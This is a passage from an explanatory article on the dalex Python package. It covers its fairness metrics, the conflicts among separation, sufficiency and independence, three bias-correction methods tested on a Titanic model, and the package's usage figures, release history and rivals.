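
PPV = TPR × p / STP

Suppose 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not, so separation holds exactly. It then approves 45 per cent of A and 24 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.53. Among approved borrowers, 89 per cent in A and 67 per cent in B repay, a ratio of 0.75. The ratios for two metrics are below 0.8, so dalex's verdict is "not fair".

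Independence and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. If the model approved the same share of both groups, and the groups had the same repayment rate among approved applicants and the same rate among rejected ones, their overall repayment rates would be equal, but they are not. Even a model that predicted every borrower correctly would approve 50 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, so it would fail on the positive prediction rate and could get no better than the middle verdict.

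A well-known dispute over which of these criteria to use concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. According to Wiśniewski and Biecek, the news organisation ProPublica expected separation, so that innocent people would face the same risk of a wrong decision whatever their group. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended sufficiency, so that a given decision would be equally likely to be right in every group.

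Counting failures cannot settle such a dispute, because it gives all five metrics equal weight, and some of them have to fail when base rates differ enough. Wiśniewski and Biecek accept that a specialist may want to consider only the metrics that matter in their field, and they cite research on credit scoring that found separation the most suitable criterion. By that standard, the German Credit model's single failure is important, because the false positive rate is part of separation. Users would do better to choose their criterion before they see the results.

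### The Titanic model's gender gap

The University of Warsaw notebook runs the check on its *Titanic* model with men as the privileged group. Women's positive prediction rate is 11.6 times men's, and their false positive rate is 17.1 times men's. The model fails on four of the five metrics, all except accuracy.

The notebook prints only ratios for the two groups, but the underlying counts can be worked out from these and the overall performance figures. The test data contain 169 women, of whom 118 survived, and 560 men, of whom 119 survived. The model predicted survival for 147 of the women (87 per cent) and 42 of the men (7.5 per cent). Women survived 3.3 times as often as men, so a perfect model would predict survival 3.3 times as often for women, but this model exaggerates the difference and predicts it 11.6 times as often.

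The notebook then removes gender from the inputs and retrains the model. The positive prediction ratio drops to 3.0 and accuracy falls from 0.794 to 0.750. But the gap narrows largely because the model becomes much worse at identifying women who survived, finding 64 of the 118, down from 113. The number of surviving men it finds rises only from 25 to 36. This would be visible in dalex's `metric_scores` chart, which shows each group's actual rates, but not in the ratios.

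### How the three correction methods work

dalex has included three methods for reducing such gaps since version 1.3.0, of July 2021. Two of them change the training data and one changes the predictions.

**`reweight`** gives each training row a weight that depends on its group g and outcome c:

weight(g, c) = P(g) × P(c) / P(g and c)

Each weight is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. The notebook calculates weights from its training rows, but the test counts give an idea of their size. Surviving women would get a weight of 0.47, women who died 2.24, surviving men 1.53 and men who died 0.86. With those weights, both sexes have a survival rate of 32.5 per cent. The user then retrains the model with the weights.

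**`resample`** aims for the same balance by dropping and duplicating rows. On the test counts, it would reduce the number of women who survived from 118 to 55 and increase the number who died from 51 to 114. The `uniform` option picks rows at random. The `preferential` option picks them by how close their user-supplied probabilities are to the cutoff. The user then retrains the model on the rows that `resample` returns.

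**`roc_pivot`** leaves the model alone and changes its borderline predictions. The manual for the R version, Wiśniewski and Biecek (2025), in *fairmodels*, gives the rule. With a cutoff of 0.5 and the default margin of 0.1, it works as follows:

1. If a person outside the privileged group has a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, the function reflects it across the cutoff, so that 0.45 becomes 0.55 and a no becomes a yes.
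2. If a person in the privileged group has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, it does the reverse.
3. All other predictions stay as they were.

The function changes only the predictions stored in the Explainer. The manual for the R version warns that the prediction function is unchanged, so other methods may not reflect the correction. A break-down chart computed from that prediction function would explain the uncorrected model.

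Wiśniewski and Biecek report that uniform resampling and `roc_pivot` each brought a logistic regression on the German Credit data within the limits on all five metrics. The model had previously failed on the false positive rate. They trained and checked the models on the same data, though they advise users to check fairness on a separate test set.

### What the methods did to the Titanic model

The notebook does use separate test data, and its results are much less encouraging. All three methods start from the model without gender. The last column uses dalex's default limits of 0.8 and 1.25.

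| Model | TPR | ACC | PPV | FPR | STP | Overall accuracy | Metrics outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gender | 4.56 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 17.10 | 11.60 | 0.794 | 4 |
| Without gender | 1.79 | 0.83 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 3.00 | 0.750 | 3 |
| `resample` | 1.70 | 0.84 | 2.01 | 0.796 | 2.77 | 0.750 | 4 |
| `reweight` | 1.51 | 0.74 | 1.99 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 0.733 | 4 |
| `roc_pivot` | 2.24 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.59 | 3.70 | 0.754 | 4 |

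Resampling and reweighting both target the positive prediction rate, but they reduce the gap only a little, probably because other columns, such as fare and class, still carry information about gender. Reweighting also makes the model worse at identifying women who survived, and it now correctly identifies only 51 of the 118.

The notebook checks these four later models with epsilon at 0.66, which allows ratios up to 1.515. At that setting, reweighting looks best, with two failures compared with three for the model it started from. The reweighted model's true positive ratio passes at 1.510, just under the limit. With the default epsilon, the reweighted model has four failures, one more than the uncorrected model.

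`roc_pivot` widens the gap from 3.0 to 3.70 because the notebook named men as the privileged group, although the model already favoured women. The function therefore changes borderline women to predicted survivors and borderline men to predicted deaths. Based on the counts implied by the ratios, the number of predicted survivors rises from 69 to 78 among women and falls from 76 to 70 among men. If the notebook had named women as privileged, the function would have moved borderline cases the other way.

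The choice of privileged group does not affect the verdict when there are only two groups, but it decides the direction of the `roc_pivot` correction. Before running `roc_pivot`, a user should check the positive prediction ratios and name as privileged the group that gets more favourable predictions, regardless of which group is better off in society. The other two methods do not require a privileged group, so they avoid this mistake.

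### Regression and individual fairness

Models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, have no true or false positives to count. In April 2021 the developers added an experimental check for such models. According to the R manual, the equivalent R function uses logistic regressions to approximate independence, separation and sufficiency. The regressions estimate how much the predictions reveal about a person's group. Values near 1 mean there is no meaningful difference. The regressions sometimes fail to converge, which may be a sign that group membership is easy to predict.

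dalex has no check for individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. Baniecki and colleagues left it out because its metrics were less settled than those for groups. Wiśniewski later described it as a long-term plan, but the changelog that Baniecki and colleagues keep lists no such feature up to version 1.8.0.

The omission also matters for the correction methods. Wiśniewski and Biecek concede that giving each group its own cutoff could give two similar people different outcomes. `roc_pivot` has the same effect, since a man and a woman who both score 0.55 can end up on opposite sides of the cutoff. A user can roughly check an individual case by plotting that person's ceteris paribus profile for gender. This works only if gender is one of the model's inputs, and it will miss discrimination through other variables.

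## Who uses dalex and how it has been maintained

Nobody knows how many people use dalex. The available figures measure things such as downloads and bookmarks, and some combine the Python package with the R one.

| Measure | Figure | Package |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 1,489 in October 2026 | Both |
| CRAN downloads | about 109,000 in a year | R |
| PyPI downloads | 37,267 in 30 days, 1,338,687 in total (2026) | Python |
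| Conda downloads | 47,964 in total (2026) | Python |
| PyPI packages that depend on it | 3 (2025) | Python |
| Public code repositories that depend on it | 13 (2025) | Python |

GitHub users star projects to bookmark them. dalex and DALEX share one repository, so a star could be for either. R Observatory counted 1,436 stars in October 2025 and 1,489 a year later, a rise of less than 4 per cent. People rarely remove stars, so the total mostly reflects past interest, and the rise is a better guide to new interest.

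The CRAN figure covers only the R package, whose downloads have slowed recently. R Observatory lists 19,500 downloads for the latest 90 days, a pace of about 79,000 a year, which is below the yearly total. Those 90 days include the summer, so the slowdown may be seasonal.

### Why downloads overstate people

The PyPI figures come from pepy, a download counter that cites PyPI's official data as its source in *The Python download index*. A download is one file transfer, and often no person is involved. Automated tests and cloud jobs that start on a new machine may install a package again each time they run. pepy's count for dalex includes downloads by automated tests.

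Some organisations also keep mirrors, or copies of the whole PyPI collection, which download every new release whether or not anyone will use it. According to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, mirrors probably inflate the counts of less common packages and hide some of the real use of popular ones. Counts can also be too low. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* notes that pip, the standard installer, keeps a local copy of what it has downloaded, so a second installation on the same computer may not be counted.

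Download counts can greatly overstate the number of users. In the 2025 talk *PyPI in the face*, Estève compares scikit-learn's roughly 100 million monthly downloads with the 1.2 million monthly visitors to its website, or about 83 downloads per visitor. At that ratio, dalex's 37,267 downloads would correspond to about 450 people. This is only an illustration, since website visitors are not the same as users and the ratio may be quite different for a small package.

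Downloads by version also suggest automation. In the latest quarter on pepy, version 1.8.0 made up 67 per cent of dalex downloads and version 1.5.0, released in 2022, made up 27 per cent. Version 1.6.0 made up 0.3 per cent. If many individuals were slow to upgrade, their downloads would probably be spread over several old versions, so the 34,300 downloads of 1.5.0 seem more likely to come from a few automated jobs set to install that exact version. Estève found something similar for scikit-learn, whose most downloaded release in 2025 dated from December 2021.

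The last two rows of the table come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. They suggest that people mostly run dalex by hand and that few developers build other software on it. The index does not cover private code, where a bank or hospital would normally keep its models.

### Published studies that ran the Python package

Citations don't separate the two packages either. The citation request in the repository's README covers users of both DALEX and dalex, and lists both of "our JMLR papers". A reader has to check each study's methods section to see which package it used, and some recent studies used the R one. *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions*, on people living with HIV, used the R package's permutation importance, partial dependence, break-down, SHAP and ceteris paribus methods. *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in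 England and Wales* used the R package to rank variables over 25 rounds of shuffling.

The 2025 paper *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research* uses dalex's Explainer and `predict_parts` in Python to draw plots that compare several explanation methods. It calls dalex "an excellent available XAI [explainable artificial intelligence] library" because of its documentation and range of methods.

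They conclude that researchers should use several complementary methods. If the methods agree, the explanation is probably more robust. If they disagree, the cause may be correlated inputs or a distribution with several peaks, and the researcher should look at the data again. The advice about disagreement is sounder than the advice about agreement. Correlated inputs can distort break-down, Shapley values and permutation importance all at once, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

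At least one published study, *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023), used dalex's fairness module to check a classifier for bias by age, sex, race, language, health literacy, neighbourhood deprivation and type of insurance. For each attribute, the researchers labelled the group with the lower risk of bad clinical outcomes as privileged: people aged 40 or younger, men, white patients, English speakers, people with adequate health literacy, residents of the least deprived third of neighbourhoods, and the privately insured. They then compared the model's performance for every other group with its performance for the privileged one.

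Clinical risk is a sensible basis for choosing the reference groups, because it does not depend on the model's results. But dalex's five standard rates would produce at least 45 ratios, because age and deprivation each have two groups to compare with the privileged one and the other attributes have at least one each. Some ratios could fall outside the limits by chance, especially where a group is small. Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a problem that affects only people with a combination of attributes, such as older women who don't speak English.

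It is also less obvious how to apply dalex's fairness metrics to pain than to lending, because neither prediction is clearly the favourable one. A prediction of severe pain is bad news, but it may lead to better pain relief. The true positive rate probably matters more here than whether the model predicts severe pain equally often in every group.

### Use in teaching

dalex's authors also teach with it. The University of Warsaw notebook comes from a course called eXplainable Machine Learning, whose materials for homework assignments 3 to 6 all use the same *Titanic* model. Fairness comes in the sixth. Students can therefore see how explanations and fairness checks of one model fit together.

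Biecek's summer school tutorial of August 2023 fitted a similar programme into one afternoon, divided equally between lecture, worked code and exercises. It assumed participants knew Python and some predictive modelling. The slides describe "irresponsible" machine learning as choosing a problem, getting the best performance on a test set and testing nothing else. The responsible version adds checks for accidental patterns in the data, agreement with expert knowledge, and changes after the model goes into use.

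The tutorial's Covid example puts part of this into practice. Participants train models on cases from spring 2020 and test them on cases from the following summer, which is a harder and more realistic test than a random split. Biecek also removes hospitalisation, fever and cough from the inputs, because the model is meant to help decide whom to protect first, and nobody knows these things before a person is infected.

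The tutorial draws on the group's book about the Covid models, which is told partly through comic strips. *Explanatory Model Analysis*, the group's other book, is more thorough and includes Python code for dalex. Newcomers have plenty to learn from, but dalex's developers wrote most of it, so it is not evidence that other universities have adopted the package.

### Releases since version 1.0.0

The changelog that Baniecki and colleagues keep shows a busy 2021 followed by much slower work.

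| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | April 2021 | Experimental fairness check for regression |
| 1.2.0 | May 2021 | More Shapley value charts in Arena |
| 1.3.0 | July 2021 | Three methods for correcting bias |
| 1.4.0 | September 2021 | Aspect module for correlated variables |
| 1.5.0 | September 2022 | Maintenance; status changed from beta to stable |
| 1.6.0 | February 2023 | Fixes to charts and performance measures |
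| 1.7.0 | February 2024 | Support for newer Python, pandas and keras |
| 1.7.1 | October 2024 | Support for numpy 2; sample weights in `model_parts` |
| 1.7.2 | February 2025 | Temporary block on plotly 6 |
| 1.8.0 | January 2026 | Move to plotly 6; block on pandas 3 |

The developers published six releases in 2021, including two small ones that the table omits, and six more from 2022 to January 2026. The last new module they added was the aspect module. Since then, they have mostly kept dalex working as the libraries it depends on changed, though they have also made small additions, such as sample weights in version 1.7.1.

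Version 1.8.0, for example, replaces `pkg_resources`, an outdated component that had started to break dalex. It also requires version 6 or later of plotly, the library that draws the charts, whereas the previous release required a version below 6. A project that still needs plotly 5 therefore has to stay on dalex 1.7.2. dalex 1.8.0 also accepts only versions of pandas below 3, because the developers expected changes in pandas 3 to cause problems.

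The full installation no longer includes ppscore, an optional package for the aspect module, because ppscore requires a pandas version below 2. In 2026, Anaconda's page for dalex still offered conda users version 1.7.0, which predates the fixes for numpy 2 and plotly 6, so PyPI is the better source for new projects.

Old versions can also give different results. Version 1.1.0 changed the random seeds used in parallel calculations, and 1.2.0 corrected how some methods sample rows. Before August 2020, dalex's own Shapley values and accumulated local effects could be wrong. Published analyses should state the version number, and anyone repeating an old analysis should first install the version it used.

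The slowdown probably has something to do with who wrote the code. The 2020 preprint lists five authors, four of them with student email addresses. According to the changelog, two of those four, Wiśniewski and Piątyszek, built the fairness module and Arena's back end. Ecosyste.ms counted 657 commits (saved changes to the code) across both languages by 2025, and Biecek and Baniecki had made 501 of them. The latest year it covered had only 16 commits, 13 of them by one person. The package has active maintainers but depends heavily on very few people.

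### What became of the 2020 plan

In the preprint, Baniecki and colleagues wrote that the next steps "shall address security, safety, accountability, and privacy". No release up to 1.8.0 adds a module for any of these four areas. The work in 2021 expanded the package's existing coverage of explanation and fairness.

The group researched one part of the plan, security, by studying how someone could change the data to manipulate a partial dependence plot, but the changelog lists no function that tests for such an attack. Accountability is harder to judge because the preprint doesn't define it. By the end of 2020, dalex could produce a saved Explainer and a fairness report, which could help an auditor work out what a developer knew about a model. It has nothing comparable for privacy.

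### dalex and the larger toolkits

dalex covers more kinds of analysis than the best-known alternatives, but it has a smaller community. shap and InterpretML deal mainly with explanation. On the fairness side, *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, a review from 2022, lists AIF360, developed by IBM, and Fairlearn, developed by Microsoft. Both measure bias and include methods for reducing it. AIF360 can also measure bias in a dataset before anyone has trained a model, whereas dalex's check needs a model's predictions.

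The most detailed comparison of the group's software with its rivals is the group's own *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020), which covers 27 R packages and adds six Python ones for context. DALEX, together with DALEXtra, is the only R entry that offers all six kinds of explanation considered. The group discloses that it wrote some of the packages, but the categories also favour DALEX. They have names such as "model parts" and "predict profile", which are also the names of DALEX's functions, so a package that follows this scheme will naturally fill every column. The table is useful for finding out which package has which method, but it is poor evidence that DALEX is better, and it does not include the Python package.

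Maksymiuk and colleagues also recorded GitHub stars in March 2021, when DALEX had 796, InterpretML 3,572 and shap 12,083. By 2025 DALEX had about 1,435 and shap appears to have had about 24,300. The shap figure comes from Ecosyste.ms' *pou-shap* page, which lists a copy of shap but seems to show the original's figures. shap therefore went from having 15 times as many stars as DALEX to 17 times as many.

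The fairness toolkits are closer to dalex in size. AIF360 had 2,598 stars in 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *fairness-testing* page, although its code had not changed for about seven months. For Fairlearn, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page lists 157,991 downloads in a month and 33 dependent packages. These figures look several years old, but they are still about four times dalex's more recent monthly downloads and eleven times its number of dependent packages. Among dashboards, explainerdashboard has 3.13 million downloads, according to pepy's *explainerdashboard* page, more than twice dalex's total.

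Estève considers comparing two packages by their downloads misleading, and small differences certainly mean little. The gap in dependent packages is stronger evidence because automated reinstallation does not affect it. For fairness work alone, Fairlearn is probably the safer choice, since more projects rely on it and their developers are likely to notice when something breaks.

dalex also has fewer contributors than shap or InterpretML. Ecosyste.ms lists 27 for dalex and DALEX together, compared with 254 for shap and 50 for InterpretML. shap is also still changing quickly. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0, of May 2026, rewrote the links to its compiled code and raised the minimum versions of the libraries it needs. Such changes could affect dalex's `shap_wrapper` option, whose charts the developers had to repair once, in 2024, after a new version of shap. Version 0.52.0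 came out four months after dalex 1.8.0, so anyone who uses the two together should test that option before relying on it.
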